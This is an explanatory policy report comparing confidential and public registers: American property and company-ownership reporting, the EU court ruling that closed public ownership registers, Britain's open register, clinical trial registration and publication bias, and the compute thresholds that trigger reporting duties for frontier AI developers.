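Confidential reporting has moved hidden wealth before. In the 2010s, governments agreed that banks would report foreign customers' accounts to tax authorities, which would exchange the information without publishing it. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate by Bomare and Herry that people trying to avoid this put up to $45 billion into British property through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016. They evidently took confidential reports seriously when banks did the reporting and tax authorities wanted the information. Publicity may well have strengthened the British register, but FinCEN's failure to check the reports and visibly act on them probably contributed at least as much to the weak American result as confidentiality did.

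### The nationwide American rule

The United States came close to a better test of confidential reporting. In August 2024 FinCEN issued a permanent rule extending it nationwide. The rule covered most home purchases made without a loan by companies or trusts, at any price (Dinsmore, *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*). Each report had to identify the property, the seller and the buyer's owners (McDermott, 2026). The rule would have closed the gaps for trusts and cheaper homes, and buyers could not have avoided it by choosing another county. It would also have covered some of the owners who went unreported after the Treasury severely curtailed a broader law on company ownership (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

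FinCEN postponed the rule's start from December 2025 to 1 March 2026. On 19 March a federal court in Texas struck it down nationwide. According to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Court Vacates FinCEN Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*, the court held that the law lets FinCEN demand reports only on "suspicious" transactions, and that FinCEN had not justified treating every covered purchase as suspicious.

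A federal court in Florida had upheld FinCEN's authority a month earlier. Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* explains that the Florida court also found support for the rule in another part of the same law, which the Texas court read as covering only practical details. Granwell and Titens (2026), in *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?*, counted four lawsuits over the rule by June.

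The government has appealed the Texas decision. FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Newsroom* confirms that nobody has to file while the court's order stands, and compliance was still on hold in August 2026. Even if the government wins, nobody will have to report purchases made in the meantime, according to the National Association of Realtors' *FinCEN Appeals to Reverse Court Order on Residential Real Estate Rule*. The rule was in force for less than three weeks, too short to show whether a nationwide confidential register would have deterred anyone.

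## How courts and governments closed or deleted ownership registers

Many countries also keep registers of who owns companies, whether or not those companies hold property. Since 2022, several of the largest have lost most of their readers or filings, though Britain's public register has stayed open. The EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened member states' registers to everyone. The US Treasury has exempted almost every company from filing to its confidential database and plans to delete most of the data it already holds.

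### The judgment against general access

A 2015 EU directive required each member state to keep a register of companies' beneficial owners. Authorities and banks could read it, and anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest". In 2018 a new directive opened the registers to the public. Luxembourg, which has many holding companies and investment funds, created its register under a 2019 law. Anyone could look up an owner's name, nationality, month and year of birth, country of residence and stake in the company.

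The owner of a property company, identified in court papers as WM, objected that frequent travel to unstable countries already carried a risk of kidnapping and that publication would increase it. A company called Sovim objected to public access on principle. After the Luxembourg register refused to restrict their entries, a local court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. On 22 November 2022 the Court's Grand Chamber declared the public-access provision invalid, as eucrim reported.

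In *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the EU Court of Justice tested the provision against Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protect private and family life and personal data, respectively. The Court considered the interference with both rights serious because strangers could use the register to build up a picture of someone's wealth and investments. It also reasoned that readers can keep and pass on published data, which makes any abuse of it worse, according to PwC's *EU money laundering directive*.

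A serious interference can still be lawful if it serves an important enough aim. The Court accepted that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing was such an aim, and that public access could help achieve it. It then asked whether general access was strictly necessary, or whether a less intrusive rule, such as the older legitimate-interest rule, would be enough. The European Commission said that legitimate interest had proved hard to define, so the simplest solution was to give everyone access. The Court replied that this difficulty did not justify opening the data to the whole public.

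Last, the Court assessed proportionality by comparing the added benefit with the added harm. Fighting money laundering is mainly a job for public authorities and banks, which already had access. In the Court's view, general access intruded on owners' privacy much more than the 2015 rule had, and the extra benefit did not outweigh this harm. The directive let member states hide the details of owners at exceptional risk and require readers to register online, but the judges did not think these optional safeguards were enough. The EU Court of Justice concluded in its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), that the measure was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate.

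The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups concerned with money laundering have a legitimate interest, because their work helps to prevent it. It said the same of people who want to know who is behind a company before they do business with it. The judgment therefore still allows outsiders with a relevant purpose to put pressure on owners. It does not estimate how many more criminals general access would deter than legitimate-interest access would. The study of foreign companies' British property can't provide that estimate either, because it compares a public register with no register at all.

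### Which registers closed, and who can read them now

Luxembourg and the Netherlands cut off public access to their registers on the day of the judgment. Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Germany, Ireland and Malta restricted theirs soon afterwards, while some others, including Latvia and Estonia, left theirs open. The ruling also influenced places it did not bind, such as the Cayman Islands, a British territory that limited access to people with a legitimate interest when it opened its register to outsiders in 2025.

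Foreign police were among those who lost access. A country's investigators can usually search its own register, but money laundering often crosses borders, and a formal request for help from another country can take a year. Open Ownership's *Making central beneficial ownership registers public*, which argues for open registers, quotes an Interpol officer on the time and effort such requests take. Investigators told the organisation that even an imperfect entry can be valuable because it names someone with some responsibility for the company.

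In 2018 Transparency International's Slovak branch searched Slovakia's ownership register and found Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, listed as a beneficial owner of the Slovak companies in his business group, Agrofert. He had moved the group into two trusts after a conflict-of-interest law came in. Agrofert said the campaigners had misread the law. An EU audit later concluded that Babiš controlled the group indirectly through the trusts.

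An anti-corruption group would probably pass a legitimate-interest test, but a narrow test can still block the search it wants to make. Ireland's 2023 rules required applicants to be working to prevent or investigate money laundering or terrorist financing. Applicants also had to show that the company in question was connected to someone convicted of such an offence or held assets in a high-risk country. A journalist looking for a crime that nobody had yet prosecuted would often fail to meet these requirements.

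The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive sets a more generous standard, which member states had to adopt by July 2026. It presumes that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest, so they have to prove what they do but not a connection to a particular company. Others, such as a firm checking a possible business partner, must show their connection to the company they want to look up. A register normally has 12 working days to answer an application, and successful applicants get access for three years.

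The directive also protects people who search the register. Owners can learn that someone has consulted their entry, but the register must not identify the journalist or campaign group. This protection may matter a good deal, because searches of Norway's tax lists fell sharply once taxpayers could see who had looked them up. However, people who would have come across something by accident have no access, and neither do data companies that want to copy a whole register and sell a cleaner version.

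### The American database

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. FinCEN kept the information confidential but could share it with government agencies and, under certain conditions, banks. Large companies and several other categories were exempt because regulators already knew more about them. According to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, about 32 million companies had to file.

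Companies began filing under the US Corporate Transparency Act in January 2024. Courts twice halted the law nationwide over the following winter, but had lifted the last nationwide order by 18 February 2025. In March 2025 the new administration stopped enforcing the law against American companies, and later that month it exempted them by an interim rule. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file, fewer than one in a thousand of the companies originally covered. The law remains in force, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

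The Treasury justified the exemption as a way to cut costs. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) estimated that the exemption would save about $9 billion a year, or roughly $280 for each company that originally had to file. It estimated that a first report would take about 90 minutes for a simple company and nearly 11 hours for a complex one. Most of the exempted firms were small and law-abiding, and banks would still ask for owners' names when companies opened accounts.

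FinCEN acknowledged that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance, and that in 2022 the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness. Although the government had a detailed figure for the cost of filing, FinCEN had not yet been able to measure the value of the lost information, and it described its earlier estimates as partly speculative. The benefits of a confidential database are particularly hard to demonstrate because investigators can rarely say in public how they used it.

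In August 2026 a final rule made American companies' exemption from ownership reporting permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the change would spare millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The Treasury kept the requirement for foreign companies because it considers them riskier. But the requirement depends on where a company was formed, so a foreign owner can avoid reporting by using an American company.

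| Where the company was formed | Owner | Did the original rule require the owner's name? | Does the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American | Yes | No |
| United States | Foreign | Yes | No |
| Abroad, then registered in a US state | American | Yes | No |
| Abroad, then registered in a US state | Foreign | Yes | Yes |

Critics focused on this gap. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections* argues that foreign criminals commonly use American companies and that the rule ignores domestic criminals. In the same statement, the head of the National District Attorneys Association says prosecutors have lost an indispensable tool.

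It is less clear how much they had used the database. GAO's *Status of Treasury’s Safeguards for Providing Access to Information on Corporate Ownership* (2026) describes how FinCEN opened it to authorised users in phases. Six federal agencies took part in the pilot. GAO found that their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low through March 2026. FinCEN attributed this to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption, but the fall began five months before the exemption. Asked whether the exemption had increased the risk of crime, a GAO official said on the agency's podcast that it "hasn't necessarily gone up". That would make sense if investigators had hardly begun to use the data. In a separate review, GAO warned that the exemption may prolong the existing risks from shell companies, and that the Treasury had not taken steps to fill the gaps.

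### The plan to delete what companies had filed

The final rule came with an announcement that FinCEN would delete the information it held on American companies and individuals. The cost argument does little to support deletion, because the exemption had already freed companies from updating their entries and, by FinCEN's estimates, they had already spent about $9 billion on their reports by the end of 2024. Deletion does protect owners if the database is ever hacked or misused, but it also makes the policy harder to reverse, because a later government that wanted the register back would have to ask millions of companies to file again.

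On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. They include Delaware and Nevada, two of the most popular states for setting up a company. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), FinCEN announced the deletion without warning or public comment, and the records might contain evidence of unsolved crimes. The states also argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains.

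Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting beneficial ownership records. Bisanz and colleagues expect a single deletion that won't cover anything filed after 10 February 2027. Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues write in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* that FinCEN will announce when it has finished but won't confirm the deletion of any particular record. Nobody outside the government has a copy of the records to compare with what remains.

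### Britain's open register

Since 2016 British companies have had to name their "people with significant control", broadly anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or controls the company in some other way. Companies House publishes the names online for free. The 2022 judgment did not bind Britain, which had already left the EU.

The register has many ordinary users. In an official review, 64% of the businesses surveyed found the data useful or very useful, and they mostly used it to look up clients and customers. A 2019 study for Companies House estimated that its company data was worth £1 billion to £3 billion a year to users, and that ownership information accounted for only about 4% of that.

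Investigators have used the register too. In August 2020 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Two financial crime specialists, Graham Barrow and Ray Blake, used British and Ukrainian records to connect the ship that brought the chemical to a network of British shell companies. They said they could tell the story publicly only because the British register was open. The register did not identify the real owner of one British company linked to the shipment, but reporters could question the woman it listed as the owner, who later told Reuters that she was acting for someone else.

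Outsiders have also found many implausible entries in the register. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners under the age of two, including one not yet born. That year the government announced its first successful prosecution for filing false company information. The defendant had registered companies in politicians' names and said he did it to show how easy it was. Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers* assessed the register in 2020 and called for better checks.

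Open Ownership argues that a register's accuracy depends on verification, and that outside readers provide an extra check. It is responding to some people's argument that a confidential register would be more accurate because owners would have less reason to lie. The errors in the British register support both of Open Ownership's points. For years Companies House had little power to reject absurd entries, and readers caught some that it had accepted.

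A 2023 law gave Companies House that power. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and the government gave existing ones about a year to do the same. This should stop people from registering owners who haven't been born, but it establishes only that the person named exists, so someone with a valid passport can still act as a nominee.

### Whether readers make a register harder to abolish

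People who rely on a register have a reason to defend it, and copies can survive even if the government deletes the original. Le Monde and other newspapers copied much of Luxembourg's ownership register and published their findings in 2021, so part of it remained in private hands after the register closed. But a copy slowly goes out of date, and the newspapers did not prevent the closure. The Court treated the public's ability to keep and spread the data as a reason against general access. A government that lets people copy a register to make it last may therefore weaken its legal case for keeping the register public, at least where the entries name private individuals.

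Journalists and campaigners who used Europe's open registers helped shape what replaced them, since the Court recognised their legitimate interest and the 2024 directive gave them a legal right of access. Six agencies took part in the pilot of the American database, but the public could not read it. Prosecutors and state governments still defended the database, but they have not been able to show the public what it contained.

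The British register was also nearly nine years old when the United States exempted American companies from reporting, while the American database had been running for 15 months and had been interrupted by lawsuits. The Corporate Transparency Act also lets the Treasury Secretary exempt whole classes of company if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree, so the administration could empty the register without an act of Congress. A reporting duty created by presidential order is even easier to remove, and a new president revoked the one for AI developers in January 2025.

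A registry can survive even if it is confidential. CFIUS has taken confidential filings for decades, and Congress has repeatedly given it more power. Buyers who file with CFIUS get protection from a later forced sale, whereas companies that filed with FinCEN got nothing in return. There are too few cases to tell how much a register's survival depends on its readers and how much on its age, its legal basis or what it offers the firms that file.

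## Clinical trial registration: what publication added to the regulator's own files

Doctors can't use a confidential register, however accurate it is. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, knew much more about drug trials than the doctors who prescribed the drugs. A company must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it plans to use in an application, including how it will measure and analyse the results. The company later submits the raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own checks. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the FDA or to change what the trial was meant to measure. Doctors mostly learned about trials from medical journals, where companies could leave out failed trials or report a different measure from the one they had planned.

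In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the published literature. They found the agency's verdict on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants it had approved, then searched for a matching journal article.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
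|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, favoured the drug. In the FDA's files, the figure was 38 of 74, or 51%. The 11 misleading articles described trials in which the drug had no statistically significant effect on the main measure the researchers had planned to use. Nine left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

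The drugs also looked more powerful in the journals, where their average effect size was 0.41, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files. Effect size is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). If the standard deviation on a depression scale were 8 points, a doctor relying on the journals would expect the drug to beat the placebo by 3.3 points, rather than the 2.5 points implied by the FDA's files.

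The FDA could still make sound approval decisions, because it had the full results and the drugs did beat placebo on average. But a doctor weighing the drugs' modest benefit against their side effects had an inflated figure for the benefit. The exaggeration varied by drug, from 11% to 69%, so the published results could also mislead a doctor choosing between two antidepressants. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

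The FDA's files were partly public, but getting them could take more trouble than most doctors would go to before writing a prescription. The agency had posted its reviews of the four newer drugs online, but for the eight older ones the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* describes a similar problem with other drugs. The FDA posted reviews of several antipsychotics as treatments for schizophrenia but not for bipolar mania, and had still not done so more than seven years after researchers pointed out the gap.

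### How public registration works

A trial's primary outcome is the main result its researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within a year. They need to choose it before they see the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If they can choose the primary outcome afterwards, the drug will seem to work whenever at least one outcome shows a benefit, which happens in about 40% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same problem affects any test whose sponsor wants a good result, including a developer's own safety tests of an AI model.

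Public registration puts a trial's plan on record. The sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for the trial) enters it on a website such as ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine. The entry states the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. If the sponsor later edits the primary outcome, readers can compare the new version with the original and see when it changed. After the trial, the sponsor submits a summary of the results, which the library checks before posting.

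A public register lets readers see when a registered trial has no reported results, and when an article highlights a different outcome from the registered one and so needs to explain the difference. Journals alone would not reveal either problem. The FDA could already make both checks for the drugs it reviewed.

### Why journals could enforce it

Congress created the registry in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, which required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members, including leading medical journals, would publish a trial only if the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began on or after 1 July 2005, and sponsors of older trials had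 until 13 September to register them. Registration rose by 73% in five months of 2005, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2008 study.

The threat to refuse publication worked because a journal article is worth a lot of money to a drug company. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) explains that sales representatives cite published trials to doctors and that advertisements rely on them. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. If a trial has a 50% chance of success, and a published success would bring in $100 million, a company that doesn't register the trial gives up an expected $50 million, when registering only requires filling in a form.

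Unlike most regulators, editors could impose the penalty without an investigation. They only had to compare the registration date with the date the trial began, and a sponsor that had missed the deadline could not go back and meet it. Britain's refusal of legal title to unregistered foreign companies likewise requires no investigation. Because nobody knows at the start which trials will succeed, a company that wants to publish its successful trials also has to register the ones that will fail.

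Journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but that is no threat to a company that would prefer not to publish. The rule could make sponsors reveal that a trial existed, but not that its result was disappointing. Turner and colleagues also note in the follow-up that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 addressed the missing results by requiring sponsors to submit summary results, generally within a year of finishing data collection on the primary outcome. It also made registration compulsory for more trials and allowed the FDA to fine sponsors that don't comply. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified and widened these duties. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, but not phase 1 drug trials, which are small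 early studies that mainly test safety.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Heart research provides striking evidence for registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before their results were published.

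Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers on the earlier trials had more freedom to choose a favorable outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, close to the 57% that succeeded before 2000.

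Other things about the trials changed too. The later trials don't seem to have set a harder test by comparing new drugs with effective treatments more often, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely, if anything. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

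Failed trials might also have been more likely to go unpublished before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no published main result for ten of the trials they looked up. Even if all ten were failures from before 2000, the success rate for that period would still have been 17 out of 40, or 43%.

A more serious possibility is that the later trials measured different things. It is easier to show that a drug lowers blood pressure than that it prevents deaths, and about half of the earlier trials used a stand-in such as blood pressure. Kaplan and Irvin list each trial's primary outcome, so readers can separate the two types of trial, at least roughly.

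| Primary outcome | Showed a benefit, published before 2000 | Showed a benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and other illness | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Stand-ins such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The success rate fell just as steeply among trials that counted deaths and illness directly, so a change in what researchers measured doesn't explain the decline.

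Better medical care is harder to rule out as an explanation. If patients on a placebo now receive good treatment for everything else, a new drug has less room to help. The institute also became more closely involved in running its trials, and journals began to demand clearer reporting. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show registration caused the change.

The timing also complicates their explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened only that year, so these trials must have registered after they were under way. Registration could still have committed the researchers to their primary outcome if they hadn't yet seen the results. But they may have already committed to it in plans filed with the institute. If so, the important change was having to state the outcome in advance, and a confidential filing could have achieved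 much the same.

### Trials that companies pay for

Oostrom looked for bias by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. The drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three similar trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without the manufacturer's involvement.

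Most of that advantage seems to have come from trials going unpublished. A company was much more likely to publish a trial if its own drug had done well. When Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the data, the advantage shrank by 20%. Many more unpublished trials probably exist, and they would account for about 50% or 90% of the advantage, depending on how many are assumed. Differences in the trials' design explained only about 4%, although that estimate is very imprecise.

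The manufacturers' advantage was significantly smaller after the journals' rule took effect, and there is weaker evidence that it was smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. The study measured the same outcomes in every trial, so less outcome switching can't explain the drop. But registered trials took place about ten years later on average, by which time Congress had passed the 2007 law and attitudes to hiding results had changed. Registration also didn't make most results public. Oostrom had results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials that sponsors registered between 2006 and 2010.

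In a follow-up, Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to study 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. As before, the FDA considered half of the trials positive, and journals had published all of those. Of the 15 others, journals accurately reported seven as not positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the average effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

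The researchers' list of trials includes registry numbers. Among the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, registered and unregistered trials had very different fates.

| | With a public registry number | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as negative | 6 | 1 |
| Presented as positive | 2 | 0 |
| Not published | 0 | 6 |

All the registered trials were published, although two appeared as a combined analysis that made the drug look effective. The numbers are very small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. The unregistered trials may also have been older, from a time when hiding failures was more common. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and critical research had put antidepressants under unusual scrutiny, and that companies might have become more open anyway.

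### Changes to the primary outcome

The register shows when a sponsor has changed a trial's primary outcome, but judging whether the change matters takes more work. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2015), in *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,238 completed trials with results on the site. Sponsors had changed the primary outcome in 95% of them, usually after the trial had finished.

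Many of the edits may only have corrected a typing error or clarified the wording. But trials whose outcomes had changed after completion had 53% higher odds of reporting a significant result. If 15% of the trials with unchanged outcomes had reported one, for example, about 21% of those with changed outcomes would have. The audit did not check whether the changed outcome was the significant one, so it can't show how often sponsors switched outcomes to get a better answer. The comparison with the FDA's files is stronger evidence of switching, because Turner and colleagues could see in each case which result the company had promised and which it had highlighted.

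Statistical patterns can also reveal selective reporting. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, studied results from pre-approval drug trials. Among trials that had not registered in advance, the number of results jumped at the point where they became significant, which luck would not produce.

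### Missing results and missing fines

The law requiring sponsors to report trial results has been in force for years, but many still don't follow it. In 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, not even a submission awaiting review. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Some of them had submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality checks. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the agency did not disclose what period the 29.6% figure covered or how it divided between drugs and devices. In Europe, sponsors post only 48% of results on time, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*, and regulators are planning stricter enforcement.

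Before the FDA can fine a trial's sponsor, it sends a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor about 30 days before the agency looks at the trial again. If the sponsor still hasn't complied, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which allows another 30 days. After that it can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to Citeline (2026).

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July, the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed no fines. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

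The expected penalty (pF) in the deterrence inequality is very small. The FDA has sent an average of about 18 pre-notices a year. With 3,000 trials apparently overdue or incomplete, each has about a 0.6% chance of drawing a pre-notice in a given year, and a sponsor that then submits the results pays no penalty.

FDA (2024) defended this approach in its reply to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group. No software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff must read confidential documents that companies have filed with the agency to check. To impose a fine, the FDA must prove the violation, hold a hearing if the sponsor wants one, and perhaps face two rounds of appeals. It prefers to spend its limited staff time on other risks to patients. It also argues that pre-notices work well, and all five sponsors that had received a formal notice by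 the end of 2023 had resolved their cases.

The right response depends on why results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. A reminder may be enough for a sponsor that forgot the deadline, but probably not for one that is hiding unfavourable results. The studies of psychiatric drugs suggest that concealment was common in the past, though they don't show how many of today's missing results it explains.

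Sponsors do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further research. Research described in RAPS's *Study* in July 2026 found that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. In these cases the FDA knows which studies the company must complete and doesn't have to search a large register for gaps.

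### Whether public counting raises compliance

Because the register is public, outsiders can count the missing results. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials with the sponsor's name and the number of days since the deadline. It also ranks sponsors and totals the fines the government could have imposed, which had passed $5 billion by the time of Turner and colleagues' follow-up. The public could not have made a similar list for FinCEN's property reports, because those are confidential.

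Reporting may have improved since the Oxford tracker started. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of trials complied with the law, whereas the FDA's figure implies that about 70% have now submitted results. But the two figures may not be comparable, since results submitted two years late violate the law and still count as submitted. It would also be difficult to credit the tracker with any improvement, because it covers every sponsor under the law, which leaves no untracked group for comparison, and the FDA was sending pre-notices during the same period. To test the tracker's effect, researchers could publicly list the overdue trials of a random half of sponsors a year before those of the rest.

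Three in ten covered studies still have no results after years of public counting, so exposure alone isn't enough to make many sponsors report. When thousands of trials are overdue, appearing on the list may do a sponsor little harm (a low R). Outsiders' complaints also seem to prompt little enforcement. Complaints and inspections together accounted for fewer than 5% of the FDA's pre-notices by early 2024.

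The counting helped change the FDA's own behaviour. The campaigners petitioned it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, impose fines and publish every pre-notice. The agency rejected the first two requests but agreed to publish. In December 2023 it posted all its past pre-notices, saying this might encourage more sponsors to comply. Since then the public has been able to see which sponsors the FDA has warned as well as which trials are overdue.

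### Delayed publication and the fear of rivals

Competitors can learn from a public entry what a company is testing, on whom and how. Congress was particularly concerned about this for medical devices, which rivals may be able to copy before they reach the market. Sponsors must register trials of devices the FDA has never approved or cleared, but the 2007 law keeps those entries off the public site until the FDA approves or clears the device. The library must then post them within 30 days. Sponsors can agree to earlier publication, and they have a good reason to if they want to publish in a journal with a strict registration rule.

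This arrangement is weak because publication depends on success. If a device fails in trials and the company abandons it, the release date never arrives, and doctors and other researchers may never learn that the trial took place. Failed trials are therefore the most likely to stay hidden, which is the problem registration was supposed to solve. A fixed delay, such as the five years for the Federal Reserve's transcripts, would protect a company's head start without hiding its failures permanently. Results from older trials can also stay hidden, because the sponsor doesn't have to submit them if the trial ended before 18 January 2017 and the FDA has not approved the product.

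Companies also worry about what they tell the regulator. The FDA now publishes its letters rejecting new drugs. In June 2026 Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that this breaks the agency's own rules, and RAPS's *Expert* reported concern that it could hinder companies' discussions with the FDA. The Federal Reserve's experience makes it plausible that companies would be somewhat less candid, but this is a prediction, and companies have an interest in keeping rejections quiet.

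It is even harder to tell whether public registration discourages trials, because a trial that a company decides against never appears in the register. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 300,000 trials by 2020, so registration has not stopped research. Companies are unlikely to give up the trials they need to get a new drug approved, but they have more choice about trials after approval, such as a comparison with a competitor's drug. A company that expects to have to publish an embarrassing result may decide not to run the comparison, and doctors would lose evidence that could help them choose between the two drugs.

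## What governments require frontier AI developers to file about training and risk

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to publish less than the sponsors of drug trials do. Their safety plans and summaries of some tests are public, but their legally required incident reports go to officials in confidence. California and the European Union had binding rules of this kind in force in December 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

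### Training size as the trigger

These laws mostly decide who must file by how much computation was used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵.

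| Operations in training | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | The EU treats the model as "general-purpose" if it can also generate language |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ | California's and New York's laws, and the American order revoked in 2025 |

Llama 3.1 is large enough for the EU's stricter tier but not for California's law. The European Commission set the lowest threshold in guidelines it published in 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

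A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, so a government can require a filing early. But computation is only a stand-in for danger, and developers can make a small model more capable by training it on a larger one's answers. California counts later refinement toward its threshold, which prevents one form of avoidance. For example, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine crosses the threshold. The EU's research centre brought together outside experts to develop ways to judge which models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission (2025).

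### The American reports that ended in 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty for large training runs. It applied to runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of top speed.

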